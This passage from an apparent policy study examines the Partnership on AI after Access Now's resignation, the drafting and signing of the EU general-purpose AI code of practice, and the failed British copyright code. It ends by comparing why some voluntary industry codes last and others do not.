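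The companies supplied much of the Partnership's money, each making an annual contribution. Wired's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) estimated from a projected revenue of $8.1 million that the 23 corporate members each paid in the low to middle six figures. The Partnership does not let companies earmark these payments for particular projects, so that no funder can steer its research, but a company can still decline to pay the following year.

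The Partnership publishes research and recommendations, but member companies do not have to follow them. The FLA, by contrast, requires its members to accept inspections, and the NTIA talks were meant to produce a code that regulators could enforce.

### What Access Now wanted

When Access Now joined the Partnership, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It regarded ethical principles as only a first step and believed governments had to back them with binding safeguards. It also wanted a balance of business and civil society in the Partnership's work. One of its staff already sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, and Access Now saw the Partnership as a way to continue that work more widely.

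These hopes were ambitious for an organisation that could not bind its members. In its resignation letter of 13 October 2020, Access Now wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It acknowledged that it had learned from its peers and valued the chance to contribute.

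In its letter, Access Now also described a disagreement about method. It wanted companies to assess how their systems affect human rights, and it wanted red lines, meaning uses that nobody may pursue whatever the benefits. It rejected approaches based on ethics or on managing risk. It sought an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, but recognised that the members' views differed too widely for the Partnership's publications to match this position. Access Now preferred to spend its time on the growing number of governments open to bans.

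This last reason would have justified leaving even a well-run forum. The complaint about civil society's role is more damaging to the Partnership but harder to assess, since the letter gives no example of a decision that companies had excluded advocates from. The equal board and the non-profit majority do not disprove it, because the complaint was about whether companies listened.

### The Partnership's reply

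Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said corporate members had already made some "incremental choices" as a result of taking part, such as Facebook and Microsoft joining a contest to detect deepfakes. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but would not name the companies involved.

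Her request for patience was reasonable, but her evidence was weak. A company can enter a contest without restricting any of its own products, and nobody outside the Partnership could check the effects on companies she would not name. Amazon and Microsoft did temporarily halt sales of facial recognition to American police that year. But they announced this in June, during mass protests over racial justice, which are a more obvious cause than their membership of the Partnership.

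The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition without saying whether anyone should use the technology. Lyons explained that it decided case by case where it could have the most effect. It had sometimes taken sides, for example by opposing the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial. Its founding principles included opposing AI that would violate human rights, which gave Access Now a basis for asking it to take a position.

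Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, while the ACLU, EFF and Amnesty International were campaigning for bans. The Partnership could hardly endorse or reject a ban if it wanted to keep all of them as members. The three groups continued their campaigns while they belonged, so membership did not silence them, but it did not help them get a ban either.

### Members, board and money since 2020

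Baidu, the only Chinese company in the Partnership, had already left by June 2020, reportedly because of the fees and its finances. Its 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion, so the fee alone is a weak explanation. Wired linked the departure to tension between the United States and China.

Some other rights groups stayed after Access Now resigned. EFF and the ACLU still appear in an undated list on the Partnership on AI's old website, apparently from about 2021. EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International were all members in October 2020, but are missing from the member lists in the Partnership's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

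The lists do not include the three groups' reasons for leaving. They may have shared Access Now's view or stopped finding time for the meetings. Memberships also lapse and resume. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, appears in the older list, is missing in 2024 and is back in 2025. In Hirschman's terms, the three groups' departures were silent exits, and they may not reflect dissatisfaction.

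Other advocates became more involved. In 2024 Esha Bhandari of the ACLU joined the board, along with five other new directors, two of whom came from companies. The ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the AI Now Institute and the free-expression group Article 19 were still members in 2025. The Partnership on AI's current governance page has the same rule on equal board seats as an older version on its former website, so the resignation led to no visible change in the formal structure.

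The Partnership's finances were less steady than its membership. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows that the organisation spent about $1.5 million more than it received in 2023, then had a surplus of about $650,000 in 2024 on revenue of $9 million. Companies provided 80% of revenue in 2024 and 53% in 2025, when foundations provided the rest. The organisation became less dependent on corporate money, though one year's change could reflect the timing of a few large grants.

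| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 128 | More than 140 (October) | More than 150 (July) |
| New members during the year | 17 | 13 | At least 4, all non-profits |
| Share of revenue from companies | 80% | 53% | Not yet reported |

### Guidance for the makers of large models

In October 2023 the Partnership released guidance on foundation models, which are AI systems that are trained on very large datasets and have many uses. The release came a week before a British summit on AI safety and after the White House had obtained two rounds of commitments from companies. The Partnership had consulted people from Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from research institutes and policy groups. Partnership on AI (2023) described the guidance as "guidelines for voluntary action". The announcement did not say that any of these companies had promised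 to follow it.

Partnership on AI's *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* has a website where a developer chooses one of three levels of capability, from a narrow system such as a music generator to a frontier model. The developer then chooses how to release the model, such as by publishing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or by offering access only through a service the developer controls. The website lists "baseline" and "recommended" practices for that combination, but even the baseline ones are only "suggested minimum practices".

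Some of these suggestions are demanding. For a narrow model with public weights, the baseline includes testing for bias, publishing the results of safety tests, and paying the people who label data more than a local living wage. The suggestion on pay goes further than the FLA's code, but an AI developer is free to ignore it. The baseline also includes deciding in advance when a model should not be released. This comes closest to the red lines Access Now wanted, but each company sets its own limits.

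Bhandari, then on the Partnership's safety committee, called the guidance "a critical contribution to public discussion", but she insisted that harms from automated systems urgently needed updated regulation. Her statement shows that an advocate can support voluntary guidance without accepting it as a substitute for law. After public comments, the Partnership extended the guidance in November 2024 to companies that adapt or host other developers' models or build applications with them (Partnership on AI, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, 2024).

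Access Now's absence probably made little difference to this guidance. The ACLU was there to argue for regulation, and the guidance sorted models by capability and risk, following the approach Access Now had rejected in 2020. Had it stayed, Access Now would again have had to choose between endorsing a method it opposed and objecting as a member.

The Partnership asked more of companies that supported its framework for synthetic media (pictures, sound and video that AI has made or altered). Supporters had to submit a case study of how they applied the framework. The Partnership published 16 of these in 2024, including studies from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and Google's followed in 2025. The case studies partly address Access Now's complaint, because they give outsiders something to examine. But the companies described their own conduct, much as British drinks firms did in their delivery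 plans, and a case study cannot show what a company would have done without the framework.

In July 2026 the Partnership on AI announced the Global AI Progress Hub, a website where organisations will record what they are doing to make AI trustworthy, and an annual report that will assess the results. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. In the announcement, the Partnership's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said the field had principles but lacked "proof". Ten years after its founding, the Partnership was still looking for a way to show whether its members' promises changed anything, a doubt Access Now had raised after a year as a member. The annual report could help if its assessors check companies' claims against outside evidence. In September 2026, Finlay called for stronger independent evaluation of AI systems in an interview for GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as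 agentic AI advances* (2026).

### One resignation and a joint withdrawal

Access Now was one of more than fifty non-profits in the Partnership on AI, which had no agreement awaiting its signature. After Access Now resigned, the Partnership could still truthfully claim a non-profit majority. By contrast, after the joint walkout from the facial recognition talks in 2015, nobody could credibly describe the remaining talks as an agreement between industry and its critics.

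In the earlier worked example, the company gained 12 from signing a code that cost 10, and 6 of the 12 came from the presence of respected advocates. If membership of a forum brings the same costs and benefits, and 55 non-profits each supply an equal share of the 6, one resignation reduces the company's gain by about 0.11. It would take 19 resignations to eliminate its net gain of 2. Real groups do not count equally, and the departure of a famous one might persuade others to leave, so the true number could be much smaller, but one resignation will rarely be enough by itself.

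A joint withdrawal is also better evidence than a single resignation that something is wrong with the process. The groups that left in 2015 had different strategies, so a fault in the talks was a more likely explanation than any one group's preferences. A single resignation may mainly reflect the priorities of the group that leaves, and Access Now said in its letter that its own priorities were part of the reason. The ACLU stayed, which suggests that some advocates still found the Partnership useful, but this is weak evidence because staying required little of a non-profit and did not commit it to supporting any particular text.

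Access Now could explain its resignation by putting specific criticisms on record, which Lyons had to answer publicly. Ben Green, a researcher, praised the group for "recognizing the power in resigning". If EFF, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International later left for similar reasons, they gave up most of that power by leaving separately and without a joint statement. If all four had resigned together in October 2020, the Partnership would have found it much harder to respond by asking for patience. The four might have won a firmer requirement that companies consult them, but probably not support for a ban that would have cost two of the Partnership's founders part of their business.

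## The EU code for general-purpose AI and the British copyright code that was never agreed

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the guidance from the Partnership on AI, but it explains how to meet duties that EU law imposes on developers whether they sign or not. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, left the drafting in April 2025. The drafters finished the code three months later, and most of the largest American developers signed it. Britain tried to negotiate a code on the use of copyrighted work to train AI, which the EU code also covers, but without a comparable law behind it. The government gave up in February 2024 without producing a code.

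### A voluntary code tied to binding duties

General-purpose AI models can perform many kinds of task, and companies build products such as ChatGPT and Gemini on them. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires anyone who offers such a model in the EU to document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with making weapons or large-scale harm to fundamental rights.

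These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The code is one way to show compliance, and a company that does not sign must show it by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signing does not guarantee immunity, because following the code is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the Act.

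The Commission can enforce the duties after one year for new models and after two years for models already on the market, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. Since 2 August 2026, therefore, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

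When the European Commission (2024) invited participants to the talks, it also announced that it would write common rules itself if the code proved inadequate. Companies at the NTIA talks faced no such fallback. The EU arrangement resembles the safe harbour that Wright proposed for facial recognition in the United States.

The earlier calculation of when a company signs needs a small change here, since the company has to comply with the law in any case. It signs if

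cost of the code + remaining legal risk < cost of another method + legal risk of that method.

Suppose that proving compliance by its own method costs a company 9 and leaves a 20% chance of a penalty of 30, for an expected cost of 15. Signing the code costs 12 but cuts the chance of a penalty to 5%, for an expected cost of 13.5. The company signs even if no advocate supports the text and signing does nothing for its reputation. If it thinks its own method carries only a 10% chance of a penalty, the expected cost of that method is 12, and it does not sign. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why advocates' support matters less to a code like this one and the credibility of enforcement matters more.

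### Who wrote the text and who had access

The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside companies. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected them partly for their independence, including their lack of financial interests.

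Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The experts published a draft, collected comments in writing and at online meetings, and revised it. They received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Participants advised but did not vote, and the experts did not need their consensus. Unlike in the Do Not Track and NTIA talks, no group could stop the text by opposing it or leaving.

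The experts also met model providers in separate workshops during each drafting round, the first on 23 October 2024. The European Commission justified these workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to providers. That is a sensible reason to consult them closely, since they know what their systems can do and would have to carry out the rules. To balance this access, the Commission had promised to give the minutes to everyone taking part in the drafting.

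Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl described how this worked in practice in their investigation *Coded for Privileged Access*. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list for the provider workshops. Sources told the investigators that the other participants never received the minutes. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings, where they submitted questions through an online tool and voted for one another's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular questions. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said participants could otherwise react only with emojis.

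Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them by then that only minor changes were possible. Many groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process, and documents often arrived with short deadlines.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to accept, because the Commission's invitation had offered providers a channel that others lacked. Defending the unequal access as necessary would have been more convincing.

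Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but headcount is a poor measure of influence, because a few hours with the people writing the text give more influence than many votes for a question. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) also found civil society divided. Some groups praised the openness of the process but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

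Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups planned to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had helped companies install Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, summarised some written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The evidence shows a commercial connection but no instance of a consultant changing the text for a client.

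Access may have become more unequal towards the end. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the experts completed the code.

### The third draft and the departure of Reporters Without Borders

The most serious dispute with civil society was about which risks a company must examine. In the second draft, of December 2024, the experts divided risks into a mandatory list and an optional list of additional risks to consider. Large-scale illegal discrimination was on the mandatory list. Microsoft and Google asked governments, in identical wording, to have it moved to the optional one. The experts moved it in the third draft, of 11 March 2025. Under that draft, a company had to look for discrimination only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific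 to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The experts' legal argument for this was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also discriminate. They also argued, on practical grounds, that a code would be easier to follow if it built on the safety frameworks many developers already had.

Several of the Act's negotiators rejected this reading, including Brando Benifei, who had steered it through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the talks for the EU governments. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the commissioner responsible on 25 March, they argued that the Act itself names fundamental rights among the systemic risks. They wrote that once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider has to assess all such risks without a further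 test of severity. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology added that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and loss of privacy, both of which the experts had made optional.

The definition gives the experts some support, but it also mentions effects on fundamental rights, which would be odd if companies could ignore them. The negotiators' evidence of what they intended also deserves weight, although a court would start from the wording.

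Sixteen organisations and individuals protested jointly in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, the European Writers' Council and the European branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whose American parent had left the NTIA talks on facial recognition in 2015. They pointed out that outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had identified, so a company that overlooked child sexual abuse material would also escape an independent check on it. They also answered the experts' appeal to existing industry frameworks, finding only one among those cited that tried to address human rights and child abuse material in a meaningful way.

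RSF went further and announced on 2 April 2025 that it was leaving the discussions, citing "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and the industry's overwhelming influence, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*. It was particularly concerned about deepfakes and mass disinformation. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said that the draft did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, and that RSF did not want to serve as a useful idiot (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*).

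None of the joint letter's sixteen signatories announced that they were leaving with RSF. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that by taking part, the groups let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that without them even the bare minimum might be lost. Another representative, quoted in the same investigation, thought the code would be "a joke" if the developers did not sign. The Commission could publish a code over RSF's objections, but it could not make the code useful without the companies. Meta and Google, which had both cast doubt on signing in early 2025, therefore had much more leverage than any advocate.

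### What the protests changed

The experts missed their 2 May deadline during what Agence Europe called an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants (*European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*). The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. It has 40 measures, according to Marcelin and Apraxine's European Parliament briefing, *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025). The table compares the last three versions on four disputed points.

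| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | Company must consider fundamental rights, then decide whether the risk is systemic |
| Publishing safety documents | Required, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, under the same condition |
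| Training data that others collected | Check it for copyright problems | Reasonable efforts to learn whether the collector obeyed websites' instructions | No measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Ban infringing uses | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk | Technical safeguards and a ban in the terms of use |

The protests over fundamental rights won back part of what advocates had lost between the second draft and the third. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, explains that signatories must now compile a list of possible risks from five types, including risks to fundamental rights. A company can no longer leave the subject out. But only four risks always require the full procedure: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies judge for themselves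 whether the danger of discrimination is large enough to count as systemic.

RSF's departure probably did not cause this improvement. The negotiators' letter, the civil society letter and the deadline for written comments all came within a few weeks of it. The negotiators probably had the most influence, because the Commission would have to defend the code as a faithful application of their law. RSF also gained little on its own subject. The final code mentions harm to democratic processes among its examples of risks but does not require companies to make their models give reliable news.

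The experts sometimes responded directly to groups that stayed. After complaints that companies should have to keep records of serious incidents for longer than 12 months, the experts proposed 36 months in the third draft. Industry comments had similar results. Under the same draft, a company could refuse an outside assessor who would not protect its trade secrets, even if this left it with no qualified assessor.

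Public transparency came closest to being cut from the code. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* reported that writers and civil rights groups had appealed to the commissioner after a Commission presentation suggested that the experts would delete it. The final code kept the conditional version from the third draft. The appeal may have saved it, or the experts might have dropped the plan to delete it anyway. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, acknowledged progress in the final text but said the real test would be how companies applied it.

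### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Adoption is therefore much better than for any of NTIA's codes.

Meta refused to sign the code. On 18 July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). If the code demands more than the Act, a company can reasonably decline the extra work. But refusing to sign does not make the law clearer, since Meta must still comply with the Act and has given up the method that the Commission has already accepted. The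 Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of signatories.

Signing does not show that a company has complied. Signatories send their most detailed safety reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code consistently. Civil society groups, which took part in the drafting, are not among the signatories. The AI Office said that, in the first year, it would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Outsiders therefore had little information for judging compliance when the power to fine began in August 2026.

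A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to record the energy their models use, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole and could not amend it. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to respond to the substance of the complaint. If the complaint is right, a company could follow the code exactly and still break the Act, which would undermine the legal certainty that made signing attractive.

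### Consent to training on creative work

Developers train models on enormous numbers of books, articles, songs and pictures, many of which they copy from the web with automated programs called crawlers. EU copyright law requires owners to opt out of this kind of copying, whereas Illinois requires a company to get permission before it records a face. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved the right.

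The code sets out how a signatory should respect such a refusal. Its crawlers must obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should avoid, and recognise other widely used machine-readable signals. The signatory may not get round paywalls. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, a summary by a network of European museum organisations, notes that the signatory may not use piracy sites either. This rule is firmer than the one in the third draft, which required only "reasonable efforts" to avoid such sites, but it covers only sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as pirates.

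The robots.txt file protects a website rather than a work. A novelist can refuse crawlers on her own site, but that refusal does not normally cover a chapter that a reader posts elsewhere. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rights holders disputed the use of robots.txt but did not agree on a replacement. The problem is worse when a developer obtains a collection that someone else has crawled. The code's second draft would have required the developer to check the collection for copyright problems, and the third would have required it at least to ask how the material had been crawled. According to the outline in Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025), the final version of the copyright chapter covers crawling, infringing output and contact with rights holders, and has no separate measure for such collections.

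A large coalition of authors, performers and rights holders had already rejected the third draft. They wrote in the *Déclaration conjointe des titulaires de droit sur le 3eme projet de code*, published by the French record industry's association, SNEP, that the draft broke EU law and ignored the legislators' intention. Helen Smith of IMPALA, which represents independent music companies, said her organisation would rather have no code, according to UPFI's *Déclaration commune sur la 3e version du projet de code de conduite* (2025).

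Her position is easier to understand given what would have happened without a code. The directive and the Act would still have applied, and rights holders could still have sued. They can also sue with the code in place, because it does not change copyright law, but a weak official standard might persuade judges and regulators that a developer had done enough. The coalition's opposition did not stop the experts, who did not need its agreement.

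The European Federation of Journalists reported that creators rejected the outcome again on 30 July 2025, this time including a separate Commission template for summarising training data. It complained that a developer has to name only the top 10% of the internet domains it has copied and can withhold information as a trade secret. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies used writers' work without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". This is a strong objection to an opt-out system, because a person who cannot find out whether a company copied her work cannot check that it respected her refusal.

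Rights holders also have commercial interests. A record company that demands control over training usually wants to sell licences, whereas the privacy groups at NTIA wanted some uses of facial recognition to stop. The writers' council has both kinds of concern, since it defends writers' incomes but also signed the letter on fundamental rights. Not all advocates agreed with the rights holders. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture, pointed out that one disputed measure in the second draft did not simply restate the directive. The draft referred to ensuring that a company had "lawful access", while the directive refers to "lawfully accessible" works. The coalition was therefore partly defending authors and partly negotiating over price, but its financial interest does not weaken its complaint about secrecy.

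### The British talks

British copyright law is stricter on paper. It lets people copy works for computer analysis without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company training a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence. In 2022 the government proposed to allow such copying for any purpose, with no opt-out, but it dropped the plan after protests from the creative industries.

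The British government then tried a voluntary code. In March 2023 it accepted a recommendation to clarify the rules and told the Intellectual Property Office, its agency for patents and copyright, to produce a code by the summer. A developer that committed to the code could expect rights holders to offer it a reasonable licence. Legislation might follow if the parties did not agree on a code or companies did not adopt it. The office brought together developers such as Microsoft and Stability AI with rights holders and cultural institutions, including the BBC and the British Library.

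The group missed its deadline. On 6 February 2024, in its response to a consultation on AI regulation, the government wrote that it was "now clear" that the group could not agree an effective voluntary code. Ministers would instead hold further discussions with both sides. The convener ended the attempt because the two sides remained too far apart, not after a walkout like the one at NTIA.

Rights holders and developers both had reason to hold out. The law already required a licence, so a code offered rights holders little unless it also made developers reveal what they had copied. Developers could train their models in countries with looser rules, because British copyright law applies only to copying in Britain. When the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.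 The High Court rejected most of the remaining claims in November 2025.

The threat of legislation was also too vague to work as a penalty default. The government did not indicate whom a law would favour, so each side could expect to gain from one. Developers could hope for the broad exception that ministers had wanted in 2022, and rights holders could hope for a duty to disclose training data. The EU, by contrast, had settled the main question before its talks began, since the directive let rights holders opt out and the Act required developers to have a copyright policy. Its experts only had to work out the details, and they could publish them without an agreement.

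A new British government returned to the subject in December 2024, proposing a copyright exception that rights holders could opt out of, similar to the EU's, and more transparency from developers. Musicians, writers and newspapers campaigned against it. Of those who answered the consultation's online survey, 88% wanted to require licences in all cases, and 3% supported the government's proposal. These figures do not measure public opinion, because people who feel strongly are more likely to answer such a survey. But they made it hard for ministers to present the proposal as a compromise.

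The House of Lords voted repeatedly to make developers disclose the works they had used. Beeban Kidron, who led the campaign, also founded 5Rights, the children's charity behind the joint letter on the EU code. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 required only an economic assessment and a report. When ministers published the report in March 2026, they no longer favoured an exception with an opt-out, but they did not propose a law to replace it. Creators had prevented a change they opposed, but they still had no legal right to learn which of their works a developer had used.

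## What separates the codes that lasted from those that did not

Civil society groups walked out of, or refused to join, eight of the bodies described so far. Four still operate: the Fair Labor Association (FLA), the Kimberley Process, the Partnership on AI and the EU's arrangements for its AI code. The other four have closed or stopped meeting. Departures alone cannot explain the difference. The Kimberley Process kept gaining member countries after losing both of the groups that had exposed the conflict diamond trade. The Do Not Track group kept most of its advocates, but hardly any website used the text it finished.

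### The cases side by side

The table shows how each case scores on the four measures of durability and on seven possible causes. A dispute over principle is about whether a rule, such as a duty to ask for consent, should exist at all, while a dispute over degree is about how far an accepted rule should go. The scores are judgements, and some could reasonably go the other way. A dash means a measure does not apply.

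| | Facial recognition | Do Not Track | FLA | Kimberley Process | Responsibility Deal | EU alcohol forum | Partnership on AI | EU AI code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Durability** | | | | | | | | |
| Text completed | Yes | Yes, but not as a standard | Yes | Yes, before the exits | Yes | — | Guidance only | Yes |
| Institution survived | No, talks ended in 2016 | No, closed in 2019 | Yes | Yes | Alcohol network closed in 2015 | Stopped meeting | Yes | Yes |
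| Adoption | None known | Few websites | About 65 companies by 2011 | 86 countries | 753 signatories | — | Over 150 members | 21 full signatories |
| Rules after the exit | Weaker | Strict | Better inspections, little change on pay | Unchanged | Weak, with worse reporting | — | Still optional | Partly restored |
| **Possible causes** | | | | | | | | |
| Binding fallback | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
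| Convener's commitment | Kept talks open, neutral on terms | Strong | Strong at the start | Members run it | Until 2015 | Tried to revive it | Strong | Strong |
| Buyers or markets demand membership | No | No | Universities | Importing countries | No | No | No | No |
| Who left | Nine advocates together | One advocate, then the advertisers | Two unions and a religious coalition | Two groups, six years apart | Six refused, then most of the rest left | More than 20 groups together | One group | One group |
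| Rival institution | No | Advertisers' own programme | One stricter, one milder | No | No | No | No direct one | No |
| Industry united | Yes, against consent | No | No | Yes, for reform | Partly | Mostly | Unclear | No |
| Dispute | Principle | Principle | Both | Principle | Mostly policy outside the Deal | Policy outside the forum | Principle | Mostly degree |

The table leaves out three useful comparisons: NTIA's app and drone codes, whose critics stayed until the end, and the British copyright talks, which failed without a walkout.

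### What companies lose by staying out

Adoption depended mostly on what companies or governments would lose by staying outside. A clothing brand could lose university licences, and a diamond exporter would lose its legal buyers. An AI developer that refused to sign the EU code had to prove in some other way that it obeyed the AI Act. None of these consequences lessened when advocates left. Companies lost nothing by ignoring Do Not Track or the facial recognition text, and few or none adopted them.

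Neither a binding fallback nor demand from buyers alone explains all three successes. No law backed the FLA, and no customer required developers to sign the EU code. In the Kimberley Process, the two causes are the same, because laws in the importing countries close the market to non-members.

The Responsibility Deal is harder to explain because it attracted 753 signatories even though there was no penalty for staying out. Signing required little of them, but the facial recognition text required just as little and has no known adopter. The most likely reason for the difference is that publicly adopting an American code carried a legal risk, identified by Kaminski, that signing the British pledges did not.

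With that addition, one explanation fits every case where there was something to adopt: companies join when staying out would cost them more than joining. It fits partly because it is close to a truism, since anyone who already knows the outcome can find a cost or benefit to match. The explanation is useful only if the cost is visible beforehand, as it was in the three cases with real obligations, where it involved a licence, an export market or a fine.

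### Conveners, joint walkouts and rivals

A committed convener can get a text finished. W3C kept the Do Not Track group going for more than five years after the advertisers left, and NTIA kept holding meetings until the remaining participants agreed. The British government gave up on the copyright talks, and no code appeared. But W3C could not make websites use its text, and the European Commission could not persuade the health groups to return to its alcohol forum. The convener's commitment therefore helps explain why codes were finished, but not why they were adopted.

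Whether groups withdrew together is more closely associated with whether institutions survived. No partnership lasted long after nearly all its advocates left, while the FLA, the Kimberley Process, the Partnership on AI and the EU code each lost only a few groups and carried on. Do Not Track is the exception, since it closed while advocates were still taking part. The pattern is also weaker than it looks, because NTIA's talks were always going to end once there was a text, and both alcohol bodies lost their political sponsors or their purpose at about the same time as they lost their health groups.

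Much also depends on who remains after a walkout. Esade's *Are multi-stakeholder initiatives fit for addressing grand challenges?* summarises a study of two initiatives that Shell's subsidiary created in Nigeria. The researchers found that the advocacy groups the company had selected did not represent the affected communities well, because their business relationship with Shell compromised their independence. Two initiatives by one company prove little about other industries, but the British alcohol network was in a similar position after July 2013, when the only health charities left had financial ties to drinks companies.

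Competition from a rival institution seems to strengthen a code only if somebody with money to spend prefers the stricter version. It clearly raised standards only once, when the Worker Rights Consortium offered universities stricter investigations than the FLA's. The FLA's other rival, WRAP, offered manufacturers a milder option, and the advertisers' own programme gave them an alternative when they left W3C.

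Industry unity explains the least about which codes lasted. United companies blocked a consent rule for facial recognition, but the diamond industry's agreement on reform achieved nothing because governments held the vetoes. Most of the large American developers signed the EU code even though Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter.

### Disputes over principle and over degree

The type of dispute predicts how strong a code's rules will be better than it predicts whether the code will survive. Advocates who lost an argument over principle hardly ever won it later inside the same body. The facial recognition text never required consent, the Kimberley Process still does not cover violence by soldiers, and the Partnership on AI took no position on banning facial recognition. The final Do Not Track text did restrict data collection, but the advertisers' coalition had left by then and the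 industry did not comply.

Disputes over how far a code should go sometimes reopened. Less than four years after the unions objected to companies choosing their own inspectors, the FLA ended the practice. The experts who wrote the EU code restored part of the material on fundamental rights that they had removed.

Pay does not follow this pattern. The unions and the FLA's companies disagreed about how much workers should be paid, which is a matter of degree, yet the minimum that employers must pay has hardly changed since 1998. Accepting a different inspector costs a brand little, but raising wages throughout its supply chain would cost far more. The distinction between principle and degree may therefore matter mainly because it roughly indicates how much a demand would cost. A rule requiring consent from passers-by would have ended one use of facial recognition altogether, so it was both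 a question of principle and expensive.

### Evidence from larger samples

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the broadest review of whether codes written by companies and advocates work. It examines the complaints procedures of 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, and the monitoring rules of the ten oldest and ten newest. It also draws on 129 interviews in Cameroon and the Philippines with workers and residents at sites covered by the FLA, WRAP, the Forest Stewardship Council or Fairtrade International.

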